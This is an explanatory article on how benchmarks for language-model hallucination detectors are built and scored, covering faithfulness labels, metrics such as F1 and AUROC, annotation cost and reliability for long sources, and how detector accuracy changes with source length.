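# Building datasets that test error detectors: source length, contamination and representativeness

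## What is a test set for error detectors, and what does its score mean?

Language models make mistakes when they summarise documents or answer questions, and the mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text. An error detector is a method for judging whether a model's output contains an error. Most of the literature calls these errors hallucinations and the methods hallucination detectors. To test a detector, researchers run it on outputs that people have already checked and labelled for errors, and count how often the detector agrees with the people. The outputs, their labels and the scoring rule together make up a test set, or benchmark.

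### One test case

A test case consists of a source (the text the output should rest on), an output, and a label. In one case from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the source is a news article about golf. It reports that Camilo Villegas hit two holes-in-one at Augusta and that the day's total of five equalled a record from 2002. The output is a language model's summary, which says that Villegas stole the show "by scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". Villegas did score two, but the record is for holes-in-one by all players on one day, and nothing in the article connects it with his pair. The sentence's label is "Fabricated", the paper's term for a claim that neither the source nor outside knowledge supports.

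Other annotators had judged the same sentence less harshly. It came from an earlier dataset, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), built from ten models' summaries of short passages. One of four annotators had called the error benign, and two had called it questionable. A label is a decision that particular people made under a particular written rule, and a detector's score measures agreement with that decision.

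### Unfaithful or untrue

The gold label is about faithfulness. A faithfulness error is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support, even if it is true in the world. A factual error is a statement that is false in the world, whatever the source says. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which the two differ. A news text refers to Taylor Swift's album as "1988 (Taylor's Version)", but the real title is 1989. A summary that uses 1989 is true but unfaithful, while one that copies 1988 is faithful but false. A detector that compares outputs with the source should flag the correction, and a detector that checks an encyclopedia should flag the copy. Both detectors would be working as designed, but the encyclopedia detector would get both cases wrong on a test set with faithfulness labels.

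Many real cases are borderline. The golf article mentions that Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and one model's summary said that he had won the Masters six times. Anyone who follows golf knows that the Masters champion gets a green jacket and will say the article supports the claim, but other readers will not. Ding and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, for claims that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. About 9% of their 2,044 sentences got this label, compared with 15% that were plainly unfaithful.

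How a benchmark treats the border cases affects the score. Ding and colleagues leave them out of their main accuracy figures. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues label unsupported claims "benign" if common knowledge backs them up, and count those outputs as correct. A detector that flags such claims would lose points on FaithBench but not in Ding and colleagues' main figures.

### The main kinds of detector

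A model judge is a language model that is given the output, usually with the source, and prompted to say whether the output is correct. A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to mark unsupported text. A consistency check has the generator (the model that wrote the output) answer the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of possible error. A probability-based detector uses the probabilities the generator assigned to its own words. A probe is a small classifier that works on the generator's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes.

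*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by how much access to the generator they require, from text alone to the full internals. The choice of generator therefore determines which detectors a dataset can test. For example, outputs from a closed commercial model can be used to test a model judge, but not a probe on that model's hidden states.

### Ranking generators and ranking detectors

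The benchmarks discussed here rank error detectors by how often they are right. Many well-known benchmarks in this field instead rank generators by how often they err. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes one example, a public leaderboard that the company Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara has since relaunched it with a larger and harder dataset.

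Benchmarks for generators and benchmarks for detectors are easy to confuse, partly because one dataset can serve as both. Bao and colleagues used the same human labels to rank ten generators and to rank detectors. The best generator, GPT-4o, made clear, unwanted errors in 39% of its summaries. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo used as a model judge, scored 58% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Both figures look poor because the team deliberately kept cases on which existing detectors disagreed. The two kinds of benchmark also depend on each other. Vectara's original leaderboard counted errors with a detector, so any fault in the detector affected the ranking of generators. Bao and colleagues noted that the detectors behind such leaderboards scored below 80% accuracy on established tests.

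### The metrics, on 100 outputs

Suppose a test set holds 100 outputs, of which 10 contain an error, and a detector produces these results:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Output is correct | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 7 of 16, or 44%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. A generator leaderboard that relied on this detector would show an error rate of 16%, when the true base rate (the share of outputs that contain an error) is 10%.

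Plain accuracy is misleading here because the detector is right 88 times out of 100, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 90 times. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on wrong outputs (70%) and on correct ones (90%), which gives 80%. The detector that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.54 here. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 changes with the base rate, because precision does. Some papers, including FaithBench, report "F1-macro", the average of the F1 for catching wrong outputs and the F1 for recognising correct ones. For the same detector and the same 100 outputs in the table above, F1-macro is 0.73.

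Some detectors return a risk score instead of a verdict. For these, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing also gives 50% here.

Detectors with similar summary scores can behave in opposite ways. In tests by Ding and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 as a model judge reached a balanced accuracy of 60% and an F1 score of 35%, while ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal signals, reached 57% and 31%. But DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, and 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. ReDeEP caught 67%, but only 20% of its flags were correct. The balanced accuracies imply that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about one faithful sentence in 200, and ReDeEP more than half of them.

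### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how the field's benchmarks differ, put the general point into a formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

*S*(*d*; *B*) = the average, over all cases in *B*, of *μ*(verdict of *d* in the format of *B*, label in *B*)

Here *d* is the detector, *B* is the benchmark and *μ* is the metric. (F1 and balanced accuracy are computed over the whole set at once instead of case by case, but they depend on the same ingredients.) The benchmark's builders choose everything except *d*: which cases go in, whether the errors are natural, elicited or planted, which labels exist, how annotators assign them, and which metric applies. Putting the detector's output "in the format of *B*" also requires decisions. If a detector returns a risk score and the benchmark requires a yes or no, somebody has to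 pick a threshold. Somebody also has to decide how many marked phrases make a bad summary when a detector marks single phrases but the benchmark has one label per summary.

The unit of labelling can change a detector's score a great deal. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against labels at the level of characters, words, entities (such as names) and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and the score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Suppose that in the golf sentence the annotator marks "tying the record" and the detector marks only "record". If the metric requires identical boundaries, the detector scores 0. At the word level, its precision is perfect and its recall is one third, so its F1 is 0.5. At the sentence level, it scores 1 because it flagged the right sentence.

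Annotators also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English model answers, each marked up by several annotators, and scored each annotator as if they were a detector, using the majority of the others as the reference. The annotators averaged an F1 of 0.29 under exact matching and 0.65 when the metric gave credit for overlapping characters. A detector that scores 0.29 under exact matching on such a test might therefore be as good as the annotators.

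The choice of unit can also change which detector scores higher. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, pooled six human-labelled datasets, 6,461 outputs in all, and tested the same detectors on marking the exact words and on marking the right sentences. At word level, GPT-5-mini as a model judge had an F1 of 0.498, slightly below the 0.518 of a classifier trained on RAGTruth, one of the pooled datasets. At sentence level, GPT-5-mini scored 0.691 and the classifier 0.638.

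Annotators who label whole summaries may not follow the usual strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts both by the strict rule and as an average that gives partial credit. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models, and on the other two for three of the five. Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, since wrongly flagging one sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful under the strict rule. The team therefore checked the models' verdicts on 492 sentences by hand and found error rates low enough for the comparison to hold.

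On one of the benchmarks, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. An annotator rechecked a sample of these summaries and found that 22 of the 28 flagged sentences were unfaithful. When a detector correctly flags such a sentence, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a sentence or a whole summary. Ding and colleagues found unfaithful claims in about 6% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote. If errors occurred independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one, so the same texts could be described as having an error rate of about 6% or about 27%.

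A detector's score depends on the task and the generator, even when the unit and the metric are fixed. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors under the same protocol. A probe called SAPLMA, applied to outputs of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 93% on tasks where the model calls software tools and 67% on summaries. A simple probability-based detector scored 83% on the tool tasks with that generator and 66% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A claim that a detector is "90% accurate" therefore gives readers very little information unless they know which benchmark was used.

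### Why a good test set is hard to build

If a score depends this heavily on the cases, they should resemble the ones a detector will be used on: long documents, sources that are not in any model's training data, and errors of the kind that current models make. Each of these requirements takes many hours of human checking, and time spent on one leaves less for the others.

Source length is the clearest example. Half of FaithBench's source passages are between 106 and 380 words long, and Bao and colleagues expected longer ones to make annotation harder and more costly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortage of long-source benchmarks partly to that difficulty, and compare a subtle error in a long context to a needle in a haystack.

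Using newly published sources prevents contamination only for a while. An article published last week cannot be in the training data of a model finished last month, but the next model's training data could include both the article and, if the team releases them, the labels.

Errors, meanwhile, have become rarer and are often small. At GPT-5's error rate, annotators would have to read about 1,700 sentences to collect 100 unfaithful ones. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 human-marked errors that their model judge missed entirely. It attributed 64% to mistakes by the human labellers and classed most of the rest as overgeneralisations or unsupported details. Finding such small errors takes slow, careful reading, and the longer the source, the fewer cases an annotator can finish before the sources go stale.

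## How long can a source be before people can no longer check it well?

As sources get longer, labels cost more and become less reliable, but there is no single length at which people stop being able to check a source. Most builders of test sets have kept their sources short for this reason. A careful label takes about six minutes when the source is a few hundred words long. In one dataset whose sources average about 1,500 words, trained annotators working alone were right about 77% of the time. PhD-level specialists checking whole research reports were right about 61% of the time.

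### What one checked output costs

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the labour:

minutes per output = *v* × (*L* / (*r* × *k*) + *c*)

Here *v* is the number of annotators, *L* the source's length in words, *r* an annotator's reading speed in words per minute, *k* the number of outputs that share the source, and *c* the minutes needed to check one output after reading the source. The table uses two annotators, 240 words a minute (an ordinary adult reading speed) and three minutes to check each output.

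| Source length | Outputs per source | Minutes per output | Outputs checked in 100 hours | Sources covered in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 10 | 6 | 970 | 97 |
| 20,000 words | 10 | 23 | 265 | 26 |
| 20,000 words | 1 | 173 | 35 | 35 |

Reading takes more time than checking once the source is longer than *r* × *k* × *c* words. This threshold is 720 words with one output per source and 7,200 words with ten. Shortening a source that is already well below the threshold saves little time. In the first row of the table, reading takes only about 12 seconds of the six minutes.

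The formula underestimates labelling time for long sources because *c* also grows with length. An annotator can stop at the sentence that supports a claim, but has to search the whole source to establish that a claim has no support. Suppose each output contains one unsupported claim and an annotator can skim 1,000 words a minute. With a 20,000-word source, the search adds 20 minutes per annotator, and the time in the second row rises from 23 minutes to 63. Sharing the source does little to reduce the search time, since each output makes different claims. Faithfulness errors are the claims that need a full search, so the cases a test set needs most are also the slowest to label. Even with the short documents in FaithBench, Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence took more time than any other part of the work.

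Having people check long summaries is expensive, and many researchers don't do it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested summarisation systems on datasets with long summaries (150 words or more, usually of sources with thousands of words). In 73% of the papers, nobody checked any long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers with human checks, most covered fewer than 50 summaries, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

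### Datasets with short sources

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) deliberately kept the inputs short in ReaLMistake, the dataset they introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. It has 900 outputs by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question can be answered. The average input ranges from about 90 to 400 words, depending on the task and the model. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours on the labels, or about six minutes per case. One person labelled each case and another verified it. If the 90 hours cover both people, the formula implies that each spent about one minute reading and two minutes checking.

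The formula also leaves out the fixed time needed for training, which was about two weeks. The annotators received nine pages of instructions and labelled five difficult practice cases per task. The team gave them detailed feedback, and anyone who made major mistakes got five more cases.

Kamoi and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard for models, but they rejected tasks that had very long contexts or required expert knowledge. Such tasks would be too difficult for annotators and for later users studying why a detector failed. They looked for short tasks that GPT-4 often gets wrong, and it made errors in just over 60% of its outputs.

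To measure the quality of the labels, the team had experts judge 210 cases. The experts' average F1 was 0.957, but accuracy was higher on Llama 2's outputs (99%) than on GPT-4's (90%). In GPT-4's maths problems, the experts found only 82% of the errors. People had more trouble seeing the stronger generator's errors, even in texts that take a minute to read.

FaithBench's passages are similarly short, typically 106 to 380 words. The version that Bao and colleagues published in 2025 contains 750 summaries, produced by ten generators from 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, with at least two and usually three people checking each one. They marked suspicious phrases, chose a label for each and wrote a note explaining it. A browser tool highlighted sentences in the passage that were similar in meaning to the phrase under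 review.

A trial with 30 cases showed that some sports articles used terms the annotators did not know and that some passages contradicted themselves. The team then inspected all the passages and removed the problematic ones. It later dropped others that contained stray captions or advertisements.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", alpha was 0.749. It fell to 0.679 when they included the "benign" label, and to 0.582 when they included "questionable" and counted benign cases as consistent. The annotators worked in two rounds, first independently and then in discussion. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

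An alpha of 0 can have a harmless explanation. When errors are rare, chance agreement is so high that two annotators can agree 90% of the time and still score about 0. This happens if both pass the same 45 of 50 outputs and each flags a few different ones among the other five. Rare errors are unlikely to explain much in FaithBench, where every generator had unwanted errors in at least 40% of its summaries. The specialists seem to have noticed different errors in the same page of text. Their agreement rose after discussion, as it should when one person points out an error that the other missed. But a persuasive colleague can also raise agreement, and agreement after discussion doesn't show how reliably people find errors on their own. Ding and colleagues later rechecked FaithBench's documents and reported several labelling errors involving the benign and questionable categories.

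The passages take a minute or two to read, so their length cannot be the cause of these disagreements. The agreement figures are also a poor guide to how people would do on ordinary summaries of the same length, because the team selected cases on which detectors disagreed.

### A dataset with longer sources

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly to address the lack of long sources. It contains 3,224 answers by three generators to questions about supplied reference texts. The longest text has 94,000 characters, or about 16,000 words, which the team describes as the longest in the literature. Most are much shorter, with an average of about 1,550 words and a median of about 470. About 30% of the answers are based on texts of more than 5,000 characters (about 830 words). With three annotators and no sharing, the formula gives about 28 minutes for an answer with a source of average length,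 compared with six minutes for a case in ReaLMistake.

Eighteen annotators fluent in English went through two rounds of training, with the researchers auditing their work and giving feedback on systematic errors. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long sources made the work especially hard.

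The second figure is lower than it would be if the annotators made their mistakes independently. In that case, two people who are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right in 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 92%, of the cases where they agree. The expected figure would be even higher here because the annotators chose between four labels, so two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. The gap suggests that the annotators often made the same mistakes, which extra votes are less likely to correct.

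For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each case. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The team then removed several weak annotators and had three of the rest label each remaining case. Where three people had voted independently, Fleiss' kappa (another measure with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.46. This is not comparable with FaithBench's 0.749, because the FaithBench annotators had discussed their disagreements first.

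To find the weak annotators, the team used a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how reliable each annotator is without an answer key. The procedure starts by taking the majority vote as the provisional truth for every case. It compares each annotator's votes with that provisional truth to estimate how often the annotator gives each label when another is correct. Using these error rates, it recalculates the probability of each true label, so that reliable annotators now carry more weight:

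P(true label is *j*) ∝ *p*(*j*) × *π*₁(*j*, *l*₁) × *π*₂(*j*, *l*₂) × …

In this formula, *p*(*j*) is the share of cases whose true label is *j*, *l*₁ is the label that annotator 1 chose, and *π*₁(*j*, *l*₁) is how often annotator 1 chooses that label when the true label is *j*. The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all outputs contain an error, annotator A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A flags an output and B and C pass it, a majority vote would label the output correct. In the Dawid-Skene model, the weight for "error" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for "correct" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the probability of an error is 89%.

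The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another given the true label, but the accuracy figures for TRIVIA+ suggest that this is not quite true. The assumption matters most with long sources. If most annotators skim and miss the same buried errors, their shared view becomes the estimated truth. The one person who reads to the end then appears to raise false alarms, and removing that person would make the labels worse.

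Annotators may have missed more errors in the long sources in TRIVIA+. They found errors in 40% of answers with sources under 1,000 characters, 37% of those with medium-length sources, and 28% of those with sources over 5,000 characters. But the error rate varies widely with the dataset that supplied the questions, from 14% for questions about Covid research to 50% for a set that requires reasoning over paragraphs. If questions from the harder sets tend to come with shorter texts, the same pattern would appear even with perfect labels. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the long cases much more slowly to separate the two explanations.

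### Whole research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well PhD-level specialists could check claims in long, AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. The specialists had to judge the claims against the wider scientific literature, so the possible source material was practically unlimited, and checking one claim could take hours. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in some of these claims and confirmed that the others were supported.

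Without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so if the specialists accepted all the sound claims, they caught only about half of the errors. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because they knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

In a second phase, software agents proposed verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided whether each proposal was better than the existing label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from reviewing the same claims several times, but the result fits the idea that judging evidence someone has already found is much easier than searching for it.

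The accuracy in *DeepFact* contrasts with the high agreement in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which also used long material. Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked the complete records of 20 research tasks done by AI agents, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. One pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. The annotators' independent judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

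Nobody can search a long document from scratch in 20 seconds. The annotators first read each record together with its web pages, so they may have remembered where the evidence was. They may also have relied on the same quick impression. Kappa would be high in either case, because it measures whether annotators agree, not whether they are right. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement does not reveal blind spots that annotators share. For long sources, hidden cases with known answers are therefore a better check on the labels, though they take extra work.

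### Ways to save labour, and the bias each can bring

**Sharing a source between outputs.** Sharing is the cheapest way to collect many outputs with long sources. In the cost table, it raises the number of 20,000-word cases from 35 to 265, but the number of different sources falls from 35 to 26. Ten summaries of one document are not ten independent tests, because generators often make errors on the same confusing paragraph. An annotator who misreads that paragraph can also mislabel all ten summaries. Sharing is most useful for comparing generators, since they all work from the same text. For testing detectors, a smaller *k* and more sources would usually be safer.

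The effect of trimming a source depends on whether it happens before or after the generator writes. ReaLMistake's evidence-checking task uses claims from WiCE, an earlier dataset that pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web articles they cite. The articles were very long, so Kamoi and colleagues used excerpts that combined the sentences WiCE lists as support with randomly selected ones. The generators and annotators saw the same excerpts, so the labels are valid for those excerpts. But the resulting test has only short sources, and it is probably easier than one with full articles, because random sentences rarely resemble the claim, while a full article may contain near matches, such as the right figure for the wrong year.

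Trimming the source after the generator has written its output can make the labels wrong. Suppose a model summarises full reports, and annotators see only the passages that a search tool retrieves for each claim. Of 1,000 claims, 60 are unfaithful, and for the other 940 the tool finds the supporting sentence 95% of the time. Annotators would label the remaining 47 as errors too, so 44% of the dataset's 107 "errors" would be false. A perfect detector that reads the whole report would pass those 47 claims, and its measured recall would be 56%. A detector that uses the same search tool would score better because it would share the annotators' mistakes. Annotators could avoid most of these mistakes by searching the full source before they confirm an "unsupported" label, though that brings back much of the work that trimming saved.

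Highlighting the source sentences related to a claim directs the annotator to the likely evidence while leaving the full source available. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes earlier work in which highlighting helped crowd workers label privacy policies faster, with no change in accuracy. For long summaries, Krishna and colleagues found highlighting useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. This makes sense, because an invented claim has no matching sentence to highlight.

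A highlighted sentence can also mislead. The golf summary wrongly describes Camilo Villegas as "tying the record". A tool that highlights similar sentences would probably pick the one that mentions both Villegas and the record, and a hurried annotator might take it as support for the claim. TRIVIA+'s instructions warn annotators not to judge by highlights alone, because the highlights may miss important information elsewhere in the article.

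Another risk arises if the tool works like one of the detectors. Ding and colleagues' tool finds evidence through a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier text, and the detector ReDeEP also uses attention. If both miss the same kind of evidence, the labels could favour ReDeEP. Ding and colleagues limited this risk by having a second annotator review each case.

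Krishna and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 120 long summaries clause by clause, and found closer agreement than with ratings of the whole summary. The typical spread between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. Part of this drop comes from averaging, since the average of many yes-or-no judgements varies less than a single overall rating. Unlike an overall rating, clause-by-clause judgements also show where an error is.

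Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rate a whole summary rely on a general impression when the workload is heavy. Their figures fit this explanation only partly. On a benchmark with only about two sentences per summary, all five model judges flagged 40% of the summaries that people had passed. On one with more than eight sentences per summary, the figure was 7%. Summary length is clearly not the only thing that makes annotators lenient.

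Judging clauses takes longer, so Krishna and colleagues also tried labelling only a random half of them. The scores ranked the summaries almost as the full set of labels did (rank correlation 0.89). Labelling half the clauses works for an average score but not for a yes-or-no label on a whole summary. If a summary has one wrong clause, annotators who check half the clauses will miss it half the time and label the summary correct. Builders who want to save labour this way should make each clause a test case and leave unchecked clauses unlabelled.

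**Adding votes only after disagreement.** At the 77% accuracy measured for TRIVIA+, the scheme of two, four or six votes needs about three votes per case on average, half as many as collecting six every time. This assumes yes-or-no labels and independent mistakes. However, voting stops as soon as the first two people agree, even if both have missed the same error, which becomes more likely as sources get longer. The dataset then labels the output correct, and a detector that finds the error is counted as raising a false alarm.

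Dataset builders can estimate how often annotators agree on a wrong label by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to additional annotators, who should preferably use a different method. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, found that any single annotation procedure was likely to miss some inconsistencies. If the first annotators started from the summary and searched the source for evidence, the next ones could read the source first and note what a faithful summary may say.

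## What does a test with only short sources fail to show?

A test with only short sources can miss that some detectors fail outright when a source is too long for them, and that others still give a verdict but may become less accurate. Outright failure is easy to demonstrate, but a loss of accuracy is harder to establish because long test cases usually differ from short ones in more than length, and because a newer model in one recent test showed no decline even at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

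### Sources that exceed a detector's limits

Many trained classifiers can read only about 8,000 tokens. The longest source in RAGTruth, a common test for them, has 2,632 tokens, so the limit never matters there. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built a classifier that reads 32,000 tokens. On RAGTruth it did slightly worse than an 8,000-token classifier, with a whole-answer F1 of 77% against 79%. The team then built a test of 337 cases from stories, articles and government reports, averaging about 17,500 tokens. An 8,000-token model had to cut the input short in 95% of these cases, and its recall was 6%, compared with 55% for the new classifier. Somebody choosing a detector by its RAGTruth score would have picked the wrong one for long documents.

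The size of that gap is less certain because a model inserted the errors and an automatic process produced the labels. Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to evidence that lay beyond the cut, but a classifier whose input lacks the support for a claim should flag more claims, not fewer. The answer comes after the source in the classifier's input, so the cut may sometimes have removed the answer too.

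A detector can also run out of memory on long sources. Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP, the attention-based detector, on the 645 test cases of TRIVIA+. ReDeEP stores numbers for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times the memory. Depending on the size of the model inside the detector, 14% or 22% of the cases did not fit on a 95-gigabyte graphics card, and the team gave those cases a neutral risk score of 0.5. ReDeEP's AUROC was about 0.60 on TRIVIA+ and about 0.73 on RAGTruth, and the neutral scores probably account for part of the difference.

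### Does accuracy fall with length in TRIVIA+?

The other six detectors that Chen and colleagues tested all had a lower F1 on long sources than on short ones. The last column of the table shows how far F1 would fall if only the base rate changed, using a calculation explained below.

| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, over 5,000 characters | Drop | Drop expected from base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
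| Model judge | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Model judge with three worked examples | 0.711 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Model judge with an optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Trained classifier | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Consistency check using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Consistency check using GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

F1 depends on the base rate, which falls from 40% for short sources to 28% for long ones. If *R* is recall, *A* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then:

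F1 = 2*Rb* / (*Rb* + *b* + *A*(1 − *b*))

Over the whole test, the plain model judge had a recall of 82%, and its other reported scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 29%. If both stay fixed, lowering the base rate from 40% to 28% reduces F1 from 0.73 to 0.64. That matches the judge's observed drop, so its scores are no evidence that long sources made it worse.

The same explanation accounts for only about a third of the drop for the consistency check with Claude, and the rest could still have causes other than length. For the consistency checks and the trained classifier, the team chose the single threshold that gave the best F1 over the whole test. If risk scores shift as sources get longer, that threshold would suit the short cases better, and a separate threshold for long ones might recover some of the loss. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because the team dropped the longest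 16% of cases from its training data to save memory.

These estimates are rough. The base rates come from all 3,224 cases, while the detector scores come from the 645 test cases. If the test cases have the same proportions of long sources and errors as the full set, about 200 of them have long sources, and only about 55 of those contain an error. The mix of question datasets may also differ between the short and long cases.

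Most sources in TRIVIA+ are short, with a median length of 2,800 characters and a mean of 9,300. A detector's overall score therefore mostly reflects how well it handles sources of a page or two. Even the "long" group starts at about 830 words.

### Tests that control for other differences

Comparing cases from one dataset removes some of these confounds. *Luna* (2024) did this with legal contracts, and every detector scored lower as the contracts got longer. However, longer contracts may also be more complicated. In addition, some of the detectors were built on GPT-3.5, and these failed completely at that model's limit of 16,000 tokens.

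A cleaner test keeps the claim and its evidence the same and adds irrelevant text. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) padded evidence with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas until the input had 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. They placed the evidence at 11 positions and asked five open models whether it supported each claim. The claims were the same at every length, so the base rate did not change.

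Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer and was lowest when the evidence was away from both ends. On one of the three datasets, Llama-3.1-70B was right 83% of the time with evidence in the middle of 2,000 tokens and 71% in the middle of 8,000. With the evidence at the start, length made almost no difference. The newer Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and on the same dataset its worst results came at 4,000 tokens, not 16,000. Extra text alone can therefore lower accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the position of the evidence. Padding about llamas is also easier to ignore than the other clauses in a real contract, which mention dates and payments that look relevant to the claim.

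*LongNovel* (2026) uses real long texts and keeps the base rate at 50% for every length. Models judge its 600 test cases, which pair summaries with passages from Chinese and English literature. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of these models.

| Model judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
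| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first four models are within three points of each other at 16,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-v4-flash leads DeepSeek-v3 by 16 points at 100,000. A test that stopped at 16,000 tokens would have missed most of that difference. The two longest lengths have only 100 cases each, so scores there have a margin of roughly eight points either way, and the dip in GPT-5.2-chat's last score could be chance. Llama-3.1-8B falls far below guessing because it repeated itself or began summarising the novel instead of doing the task, and replies without a verdict count as wrong.

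Splitting the source into pieces avoids very long inputs, but checking a summary piece by piece gives a detector more chances to flag a correct summary by mistake. The team matched 75-character pieces of each summary with the most similar parts of the source, and passed a summary only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens the summaries are about 1,200 words long, or roughly 95 pieces in English. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of correct pieces, independently of one another, would flag 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or 62%, of correct summaries of that length. With this method DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% to 51% at 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2-chat rose slightly from 81% to 83%. A test with one-paragraph outputs would hardly reveal this difference.

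The labels are the main weakness of *LongNovel*. Some of the errors occurred naturally in summaries written by three models, but other models labeled which of those summaries were wrong. The rest of the errors were planted. Two annotators checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. DeepSeek-v4-flash's scores may therefore be steady partly because the errors are easy to spot, or because its answers match those of the models that assigned the labels.

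### Automatic scoring of long documents

Leaderboards for generators have already moved to long sources. In late 2025 Vectara replaced its set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words). Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a set of 1,719 requests about supplied documents, has the same maximum length. Detectors, rather than people, label the outputs on both leaderboards.

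Vectara scores every summary with its own detector, HHEM, and its announcement of the new leaderboard reports no human check of HHEM on the longer articles. The company found that measured error rates generally rise with article length. Generators may well make more errors on long articles. They may also write longer summaries, because the prompt allows up to 20% of the article's length, and a longer summary has more chances for an error.

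A third possibility is that HHEM raises more false alarms on long articles. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error at every length and the detector always catches 80% of them. If its false-alarm rate is 2% on short articles and 8% on long ones, the measured error rate rises from about 6% to about 12%, even though the generators did no worse. Human labels on a few hundred long summaries would help distinguish these explanations.

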